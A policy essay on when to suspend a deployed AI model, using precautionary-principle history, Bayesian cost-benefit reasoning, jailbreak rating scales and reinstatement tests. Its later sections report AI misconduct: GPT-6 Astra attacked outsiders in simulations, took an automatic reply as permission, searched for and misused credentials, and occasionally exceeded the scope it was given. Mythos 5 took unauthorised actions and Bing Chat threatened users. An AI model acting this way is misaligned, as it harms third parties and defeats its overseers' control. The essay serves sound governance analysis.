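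Developers also have less reason to suspend a model if they can add safeguards. If a new filter removes the danger, suspension causes major disruption for no benefit, and a developer that patches quickly is behaving responsibly. The harder case is when the patch is weak or isn't ready. Anthropic's old policy required any interim measure to give "the same level of assurance" as the full protections, and required the company to take the model down if none did. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's governance framework has a rule for a released model that the company has tried and failed to fix.

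## How should a false alarm be weighed against waiting for harm?

Critics of precaution say that when regulators act on suspicion, the suspected danger often turns out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They collected critics' examples by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 supposed false alarms, including acid rain, mobile phones and the MMR vaccine, and concluded that only four were actually false alarms.

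### What became of the 88 alarms

Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk was absent. They classed 28 of the 88 cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no regulator had acted. In seven cases they thought critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by judging nuclear power on accidents and ignoring its waste. In six, removing one risk could have created another. For instance, banning nitrites in bacon might have prevented some cancers but made botulism more likely.

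The four genuine false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease that returned less severely in 1971 than the US Department of Agriculture had feared, and the 1976 swine flu. Early that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the 1918 strain, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Two small studies, one on six volunteers and one on monkeys, suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. No pandemic came, and about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths.

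Even so, Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, because the virus could have killed millions if it had returned. Acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable, given what officials knew at the time.

Four in 88 does not measure how often precaution goes wrong, because most of the cases came from a few books and articles whose writers had set out to find excessive regulation. The list therefore leaves out warnings that nobody disputed, which would lower the rate, and it also leaves out false alarms that nobody publicised, which would raise it. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled, one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the undecided cases also proved harmless, the share would rise to nearly a third.

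Many cases stay undecided because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. As of 2013, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cyclamate, the sweetener that the FDA banned in 1969, was still undecided.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the journal version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled highly uncertain risks as real. He said, for example, that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of danger from dioxin. If he is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the undecided cases or the false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that their classification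 was partly subjective and say they set out their criteria so that other researchers could repeat the work.

The bigger difficulty in applying the review to AI is that it describes regulators who were already hard to persuade. Hansen and Tickner suggest that there were few false alarms partly because agencies try hard to avoid them, knowing that the affected industry will fight back. A government that suspended a model over one jailbreak report would be using a much lower standard of evidence and would probably be wrong more often.

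### How likely is the danger after one bad test?

The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends on how common dangerous models are and how many harmless ones the test also flags. The same is true of chemicals that fail rodent tests. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

Suppose that 5% of models like the one in question are truly dangerous, meaning that they would let someone cause a catastrophe that this person could not otherwise cause. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models, but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are harmless and the test flags 190. Of the 230 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, or about 17%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one line:

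*P*(danger, given a failed test) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.174

Failing the test more than triples the chance that a model is dangerous, to 17%, but the model is still probably harmless. Catching every dangerous model would raise that chance only to 21%, whereas cutting the share of harmless models that fail from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%. Evaluators who want officials to act on their results should therefore focus on reducing false positives.

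The starting estimate of how many such models are dangerous matters just as much. If it were 20%, a failed test would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to 50%. The administration in effect argued for a higher starting estimate when it claimed that only models at the level of Mythos were worrying.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the flagged model also fails a second test of the same quality, the chance of danger rises from 17% to 46%, and if it passes, the chance drops back to 5%. Rerunning the first test does not count, because it would repeat any flaw in the design. Four rat studies agreed about saccharin, and they were all wrong about people for the same reason. A useful second test of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders would change the design, for example by switching the classifiers on and using ordinary customer tasks.

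None of these figures includes the consequences of a mistake. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends risk assessments that leave values out. He argues against what he describes as a common view among philosophers, that assessors must consider the consequences of error before they accept a hypothesis. His approach is practical for a suspension because a developer and a regulator who disagree about how bad a mistake would be can still agree on the 17%.

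### Comparing the benefit with the cost

Officials should suspend the model if

*chance of danger × daily chance of harm × size of loss × share of risk removed > daily cost of suspension*

The daily chance of harm is the chance that somebody causes the catastrophe on a given day if the model is dangerous. The share of risk removed is the fraction of that chance that suspending the model eliminates, which is less than all of it because some attackers will use another model instead. The daily loss from suspension includes customers' lost work, the developer's lost revenue, and any injuries that the shutdown causes.

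Suppose the daily chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the loss would be $500 billion, and suspension removes 30% of the risk. The benefit of suspension is then 0.174 × 0.001 × $500 billion × 0.30, or about $26 million a day, which justifies a suspension that costs $10 million a day. If good rival models reduce the share of risk removed to 10%, the benefit drops to about $9 million a day, and officials should leave the model on sale.

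| Situation | Chance of danger | Daily chance of harm | Share of risk removed | Daily benefit | More than $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | $7.5 million | No |
| After one failed test | 17% | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | $26 million | Yes |
| One failed test, good rival models | 17% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $9 million | No |
| Two failed independent tests, good rival models | 46% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $23 million | Yes |
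| One failed test, then one passed | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | $7.5 million | No |
| One failed test, rarer harm | 17% | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | $2.6 million | No |

A 1 in 1,000 daily chance of catastrophe amounts to about a 31% chance within a year. Someone who thinks the daily chance is closer to 1 in 10,000 should oppose the suspension in this example, even after the failed test.

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that other public models could do the same things. If that was right, suspending Fable 5 removed almost no risk, and no estimate of the possible loss could justify it. Rival models also reduce the harm a suspension does to honest customers, who can switch to them. The case for suspension is therefore strongest when a model has one rare, dangerous ability that few customers need, because most customers can switch to another model but attackers cannot.

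The rule as written compares suspension with doing nothing, but a developer can usually add a filter instead. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a day and removes 25% of the risk, while suspension removes 30%. Choosing suspension over the filter adds about $4 million a day in safety benefits but costs another $9 million, so officials should choose the filter.

With the 30% figure, suspension is the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 7%, so officials who followed the rule would suspend many models that were probably harmless. The economist Talbot Page reached a similar conclusion about environmental risks in the 1970s. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Page argued that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, a "reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to act on, even if the harm will probably not occur.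 The National Academies add that such caution protects people only if removing the suspect product causes no large losses elsewhere and creates no serious new risk. Suspending a model that a hospital relies on would fail both conditions.

### When a short pause pays for itself

A pause can be worth more than this calculation suggests if it speeds up a better test. When good rival models are available, each day of suspension loses about $1.3 million on balance. Suppose the developer would finish a second, independent test in five days if its product were off the market, but in 35 days if the product were still earning money. A five-day pause then loses about $6.5 million. There is a 30% chance that the model fails the second test, in which case each further day of suspension is worth about $13 million, so learning the result 30 days sooner is worth about $117 million on average (0.30 × 30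 × $13 million).

If the developer would have finished the test in five days anyway, the pause achieves nothing and the $6.5 million is wasted. Evaluators can test a copy of a hosted model while customers keep using it, whereas the operator of Davis-Besse had to shut down the reactor to inspect it properly. So for AI, a pause is useful mostly because it gives the developer a reason to hurry. AMVAC had no such reason while it could keep selling DCPA.

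The pause is also wasted if officials would restore the model, or keep it off, whatever the test result. Some costs do not depend on the length of the pause, because a sudden shutdown breaks customers' applications on the first day and some customers never come back. In this example, a one-time cost of more than about $110 million would cancel the gain from pausing.

During the swine flu scare, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never really discussed this, and that the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. A developer that has prepared can switch off a hosted model within hours, so waiting is much safer than it was with flu, but only if there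 is some sign of trouble before the disaster. A developer's logs might show a customer building a hacking tool, but they are much less likely to show someone making a pathogen, because the laboratory work happens elsewhere and the request may have looked like ordinary biology.

### The case against waiting for proof

Bengio and colleagues say the "evidence dilemma" arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They do not say whether to act early or wait, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that their report makes no specific policy recommendations.

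Their worry that governments acting too early will entrench measures that do not work applies less to a suspension than to a law. A poor law can last for decades, while the FDA reversed its advice on Rotarix in about two months. But a reversible decision may still last a long time. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization did not declare irradiated food safe until 1981. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into the original decision.

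Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof can stop anyone from gathering the proof. Companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record led engineers to take warnings less seriously. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

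These are all cases in which the warning was right, and someone who studied only tobacco and Challenger would conclude that officials should always act. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings had the same bias, since every case in it was a missed alarm. Reading only the critics of regulation would mislead in the other direction, toward never acting. The history shows that industries sometimes ask for more evidence in bad faith, but not how often early warnings are right, and a company that calls a test result weak may be correct.

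Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, such as duties to test, keep records and report incidents. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. A suspension is clearly substantive, so their argument applies to it with less force than to process rules, which cost little and would supply the evidence needed to decide on a suspension. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required developers to have independent outsiders assess their models' risks.

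### Protecting the targets instead

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) lists three features that should make people demand a stronger justification for a measure: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. The later order against Fable 5 had all three.

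Their practical argument is that a restriction gains little time, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Better defences work whichever model the attacker uses. For cyberattacks they propose paying people to report security flaws and using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. In terms of the calculation above, they think suspension removes a small share of the risk, and that this share shrinks every month. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) adds that relying on restrictions creates a single point of failure. If the restricted model's weights leak, a country that has neglected its other defences is exposed all at once.

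Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access might help in the short run, which is all a suspension is meant to do. The extra months are most useful to the badly defended organisations they worry about. A hospital, for example, might make a good start on repairing its network before an open-weight model catches up. So resilience and suspension support each other, provided that somebody uses the time to improve defences. If nobody does, the suspension only postpones the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it does little good.

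Their argument is also mainly about misuse. They object that restrictions punish the toolmaker for the crimes of others, which is a fair point about jailbreaks but does not fit a model that attacks outsiders unasked. In that case there is no criminal to blame, and the developer made the model that did the harm. There is also no attacker who could switch to a rival model. Taking the model off the market prevents nearly all the harm it would do unasked, except where customers move to another model with the same fault. AISI's later run of its supply-chain exercise, in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders about twice as often as Astra, suggests that this exception could be large.

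### How far to trust the numbers

An expected-cost calculation for a suspension multiplies several guesses together. If each of the four factors in the $26 million estimate were three times too high, the true benefit would be about $0.3 million a day. If each were three times too low, it would be $2.1 billion a day. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but a range this wide can support almost any decision.

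In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of forecasts of human extinction from AI, because the people affected could reasonably reject those forecasts. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a dependable theory. Extinction from AI has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

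In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in policy because people who commit to a number can be held to it once the outcome is known. Narayanan and Kapoor have a counterargument. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of them was better. A record of good predictions is therefore almost no evidence of whether somebody exaggerates rare dangers.

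A second problem is that a large enough possible loss would justify suspending nearly every capable model. If the loss in the example were $50 trillion instead of $500 billion, suspension would be justified whenever the chance of danger was above about 0.07%. A model that began with a 5% chance of being dangerous and then passed three independent tests would still have a 0.08% chance, so officials would have to suspend it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely it is that God exists. Officials who use the calculation need to limit the losses they count, or to count a loss only after a test has given a specific reason to expect it.

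But the objection does not favour leaving the model on sale, because whoever decides to do that is also judging, usually without saying so, that the chance of harm is small enough to accept. Some of the inputs are also easier to estimate than others. Evaluators could eventually measure how often a test flags harmless models by comparing test results with what models do in use. Past cyberattacks give some guide to how often criminals strike and how much damage they do. There is no comparable record for a pandemic engineered with a model's help.

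The calculation is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for producing an answer. Someone who opposes the suspension in the example has to think that the chance of danger is below 7%, or that attacks are rarer, the loss is smaller, rivals are better or the shutdown costs more than the example assumes. Most of these beliefs would lead to different tests, some of which take only days. Anthropic and the government spent part of June arguing about whether the bypass was serious, but neither side said publicly what result would change its mind.

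### Alarms that wear out

The rule can be right even if most of the suspensions it produces are false alarms. If each suspended model had a 17% chance of being dangerous, about five in six would be harmless. Officials might understand that stopping the sixth meant suspending the other five, but the public and the developers would see a regulator that was usually wrong, and they might ignore it when it was right.

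The swine flu episode offers some evidence for this worry. Hansen and Tickner report that the press accused officials of incompetence and of mismanaging public money, and that more than 4,100 lawsuits followed. But that was a single false alarm, and it injured people, so it does not show how people would respond to a series of harmless ones, or whether they would forgive a regulator that had announced the odds in advance.

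The calculation can include lost trust. In the $26 million example, a 20-day suspension has a net gain of about $320 million. Since 83% of such suspensions would be false alarms, each false alarm would have to do about $390 million of damage to trust to cancel that gain. Nobody knows the true figure, but it would be much lower if officials explained their evidence at the time, as American health officials did with Rotarix and Lutnick did not with Fable 5. If a regulator says "there is a one in six chance that this model is dangerous, and we will know more in a week", a clean result does not prove the regulator wrong.

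Suspending a model may also discourage companies from reporting flaws in their partners' models to regulators. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led within days to the shutdown of a product made by a company in which Amazon had invested billions.

Companies in other industries already avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against letting engineers describe design faults in emails, because a lawyer might later use the emails against the business. They conclude that companies will tend to keep dangers out of their records unless a law requires them to document what they find. A company that must report every serious finding no longer has to decide whether to report, but it can still avoid testing. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to test, using evaluators whom the developer does not choose and whose pay does not depend on the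 model staying on sale.

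## What should trigger a suspension, and what should end it?

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, nobody had published a standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic later complained that developers had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Companies and a think tank have since proposed several standards, and an older proposal would have developers set the threshold before they release a model.

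### Writing the trigger down first

O'Brien and colleagues want every developer to have a plan for *deployment corrections*, their name for everything from blocking one user to shutting a model down. The plan would match each foreseeable danger with the evidence that should trigger a response. In their example, the danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen or a harmless organism that requires the same skills. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to customers for whom losing it would be unsafe. Everybody else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the fault.

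This trigger can be used before anyone is hurt, because an evaluator could design the harmless organism in a test. O'Brien and colleagues add that one danger may need several triggers, including a model's ability in fields such as virology. A virology trigger would have to be set carefully, because the models in the Boston laboratory trial had high biology scores but did not help beginners finish more often.

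The plan also has to name who may act. O'Brien and colleagues propose automating the response when people would be too slow, for example to block text about designing a pathogen, and keeping a manual route because no list of triggers will cover every danger. They point to Toyota, where any worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord, and to Amazon, where customer service staff can pull a defective product from sale. A developer could give its safety staff similar power over a model. A chief executive who wanted to keep selling the model would then have to overrule them, which is harder to do quietly than ignoring a written warning.

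Customers need a plan too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts allow for deployment corrections and that safety-critical customers arrange a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Such preparation can make a suspension worthwhile by lowering its cost. In the last section's invented example, good rival models cut the benefit of suspension to $9 million a day, less than its cost of $10 million. If fallbacks reduced the cost to $8 million, officials should suspend. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) endorses the same toolkit and stresses that developers need continuous logging and monitoring, without which they could not tell whether most triggers had been met.

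### Stopping together

A developer that pulls its model alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and attackers may switch to the rival too. *Coordinated pausing* is meant to solve this by having several developers stop when a test shows that one of their models is dangerous. Developers also have a technical reason to coordinate, since an attack on one model may work on others. In O'Brien and colleagues' story about Company C and the airborne rabies, officials and rival companies meet at once to discuss whether to withdraw other models or return them to weaker versions.

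Competition law limits how far developers can coordinate a suspension. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to share their triggers and threat models, but only as far as antitrust law allows. Sharing a warning is easier to defend than agreeing to stop selling, because an agreement among competitors to stop selling restricts supply, which competition law exists to prevent. A company could also use safety as a pretext for a pause that holds back a rival. Developers run less legal risk if each decides for itself after hearing the same warning, but then any of them can decide to keep selling. A regulator could order them all to stop if it had the power to do so and evidence about each model.

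An order against one company can also slow the others without any agreement. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models from the public and released them in stages, apparently because the Fable 5 affair had alarmed it. But companies that slow down because they fear an order may be reacting to politics, and may become less cautious once the fear passes.

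### Rating a jailbreak

The scale that Anthropic began drafting in June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has four parts:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different attacks or targets it works on.
- Ease of use in an attack: how little work and skill somebody who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
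- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

In a fuller draft in July, Anthropic added the four scores and converted the total into a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), each several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Adding the scores can understate how dangerous a jailbreak is. Suppose a jailbreak let an expert find a single devastating flaw in software that everybody uses. It would score zero for breadth, and zero for discoverability if whoever found the jailbreak kept it secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* similarly argues that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. Anthropic's draft deals with this by treating the total as a minimum. Scorers can raise the level, for instance because one output is severe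 enough by itself or because nobody can fix the fault soon, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

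This moving comparison suits a decision about one model, because suspending that model removes only the danger it adds beyond other tools. It is a bad way to judge whether the whole industry has become too dangerous, because it misses how small increases in risk add up, which Bengio and colleagues warn about. Anthropic's old weapons policy, which compared every model with the online resources of 2023, was better for that purpose.

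A later version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum scores nearly the same four things from zero to three and also lets capability gain limit the final rating. A jailbreak gets three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful to an attacker as it would be with no safeguards. The Forum opened version 1.0 for comment until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

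Both scales rate a jailbreak by what somebody has shown it can do, which may be less than it can actually do. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding scores zero on either scale. But a tester who tried only easy targets would also give zero to a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's rarest skills.

The scales also don't settle when to suspend. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately, but its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, so the harm has already happened. Techzine objects that a company that has just been through a suspension is trying to write the rules for its whole industry. The ratings would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned them, because a developer rating jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to find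 little capability gain.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models before rating it. The rating would cover *depth*, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone. Neither industry scale scores depth separately. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agent tasks.

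CNAS then matches the response to the rating, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. It does not specify the rating at which access should end. Its evaluators would also not be entirely impartial, since the NSA had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Six questions for the decision-maker

The jailbreak scales cannot rate a model that misbehaves unasked, because no attacker is involved. O'Brien and colleagues' framework covers such a model but leaves the strength of evidence to each developer. Together with the precedents from other industries, the proposals suggest six questions that apply to any test finding:

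1. Has someone independent repeated the finding? This should be someone who neither sells the model nor gains from its removal. A test with a different design is worth more than a rerun of the first one.
2. Does it hold with the safeguards on? For a dangerous tendency, evaluators should test the product as customers get it. A jailbreak has already beaten one layer of protection, so the question is whether the others, such as account checks and later review of suspicious activity, would stop an attacker in time.
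3. What does the model add to tools already available? For misuse, evaluators should compare it with other models on the hardest tasks it can do. For unasked behaviour, they should compare it with whatever customers would use instead.
4. How severe and how reversible is the harm? A company can restore a wiped server from a backup, but nobody can call back stolen records or an escaped pathogen.
5. Would a lesser measure do? It has to work, and work soon enough. O'Brien and colleagues' Company C considered keeping its model available to trusted customers, and decided against it because hackers could have taken over those customers' accounts.
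6. Who decides, how fast, and with what review? Somebody must be able to act within hours, and somebody else must be able to overturn the decision within weeks.

If the model adds nothing to the danger, or a lesser measure would remove nearly all of it, officials should leave the model available whatever the other answers are. When an important answer is missing and the possible harm is limited or repairable, the developer should tighten its safeguards while evaluators look for the answer. If the harm could be catastrophic and permanent, a short suspension is reasonable while they look, as long as they start the same day.

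### Bringing a model back

The power to stop a drug trial is separate from the power to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. An independent safety board then investigates and recommends restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with extra tests. Regulators accept the advice or ask for more information. This can be slow when a product crosses borders. AstraZeneca had to satisfy regulators in five countries before it could resume one of its trials. A hosted model with customers in many countries could face similar delays.

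An order to suspend a model should therefore have an expiry date. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so Commerce never had to justify keeping it. An emergency pesticide order can lapse after 90 days. AI tests are faster than animal studies, and 30 days would have been enough for Fable 5, which came back in under three weeks. A dangerous model could return because officials missed a deadline, so they should be able to renew the order, but only by publishing new evidence or explaining why the test is not finished.

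The order should also name the test that the model has to pass, with a pass mark. Requiring a perfect score on a short test would keep many adequate repairs off the market. Suppose officials want a new classifier to miss fewer than 1% of attempts, which is about what Anthropic claims for its repair of Fable 5. If the attempts are independent, 300 in a row without a miss would establish this with 95% confidence. But a classifier that really misses 0.5%, which meets the standard, would fail that test 78% of the time. With 3,000 attempts and up to 20 misses allowed, the same classifier would pass about 92% of the time, while one that misses 1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

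A developer that knows the exact test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault. The evaluators should therefore keep some variations of the test secret, and an independent party should run it. O'Brien and colleagues' measures include a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it, although Company C in their story only "may" ask outsiders to certify its repair.

Even an independent retest can miss jailbreaks. After Fable 5's return, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced that the nonprofit FAR.AI, using a basic set of attacks, had found no universal jailbreak in that model or in GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers reports that one has been found in Sol, either before or after the announcement. A clean retest is good evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers tried, so the order should name those kinds.

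A suspension can also end without a repair. Once several other models have the capability that prompted the suspension, keeping one model off the market protects almost nobody. Officials should then lift the order and explain why, so that nobody mistakes the model's return for a finding that it is safe.

### Applying the questions to Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The table uses evidence published by early December 2026, including what became known after the shutdown.

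| Question | Fable 5 bypass | GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent repeat? | None published; Anthropic reran the task and CAISI tested the safeguards | Partly; AISI saw the behaviour in several versions of its own test |
| Safeguards on? | Yes | Unknown; AISI tested with the cyber classifiers off |
| What does the model add? | Nothing on Amazon's examples; unknown on hard targets | More attacks than Sol, fewer than Mythos 5 |
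| How severe and reversible? | Minor on Amazon's examples; grave if the bypass opened rarer skills | Serious and hard to undo if an attack succeeded |
| Would a lesser measure do? | Yes, once Anthropic had trained the new classifier | Probably, but nobody has published a test |
| Who decides, how fast, what review? | Commerce Secretary, within hours, with no hearing or expiry date | OpenAI, with no deadline |

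For Fable 5, the most important unknown is what the bypass could do on hard targets. The public did not know this on 12 June and still does not. A quick measure short of suspension was also less attractive than it looks in hindsight, because the researchers had disguised security work as ordinary maintenance. A filter put together in an afternoon would have had to block a great deal of ordinary programming.

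If officials sincerely feared that the bypass unlocked Mythos-level skills, a suspension of a week or two was defensible, provided the order specified a test of Amazon's technique on hard targets. The suspension would have been much harder to defend once that test found no such skills. Lutnick's order specified no test, so no result could have obliged him to lift it. Anthropic took until 30 June to publish its comparison with weaker models. If CAISI had confirmed that comparison, it would have been a strong reason to end the suspension early.

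GPT-6 Astra is nearly the reverse case. AISI showed convincingly that the model attacks outsiders in simulations, but not that an attack would get past the product's safeguards. OpenAI could test this by rerunning AISI's 90 scenarios five times each with the classifiers on. If no attack got through in 450 runs, the true rate of attacks getting through in those scenarios would probably be below 0.7%, or below about 3% if runs of the same scenario always have the same outcome. If attacks did get through, the case for suspension would be much stronger.

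Some evidence comes from the real internet rather than simulations, but it concerns another company's model. Willison quotes AISI as saying that the unauthorised actions in its July exercise, most of them by Mythos 5, failed and caused no harm that AISI knows of. The exercise shows that such behaviour can carry over from simulations to the real internet, but it doesn't show how often Astra's would.

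Several measures short of suspension look promising for Astra. Help Net Security reports that the model often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. OpenAI could require a person to answer these requests, or make refusal the default. OpenAI would have to test whether Astra obeys a refusal, because the model still occasionally attacked simulated outsiders after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

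Going back to GPT-5.6 Sol is another option, but it is not clearly safer. Sol attacked outsiders far less often than GPT-6 Astra in AISI's scenarios, but it drew more than twice as many serious flags when OpenAI replayed ordinary coding work by its staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and that in one flagged case Astra used an extracted credential to read Slack messages.

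Help Net Security reports that in the December hacking results, Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into AISI's hardened network, which Sol never managed to do. A tendency to attack outsiders is more dangerous in a model that can succeed. On the published evidence, OpenAI should still tighten Astra's safeguards and run the test with the classifiers on before it considers a suspension, but it now has less excuse for not running that test. If it doesn't, the European Commission could open an evaluation and run the test itself.
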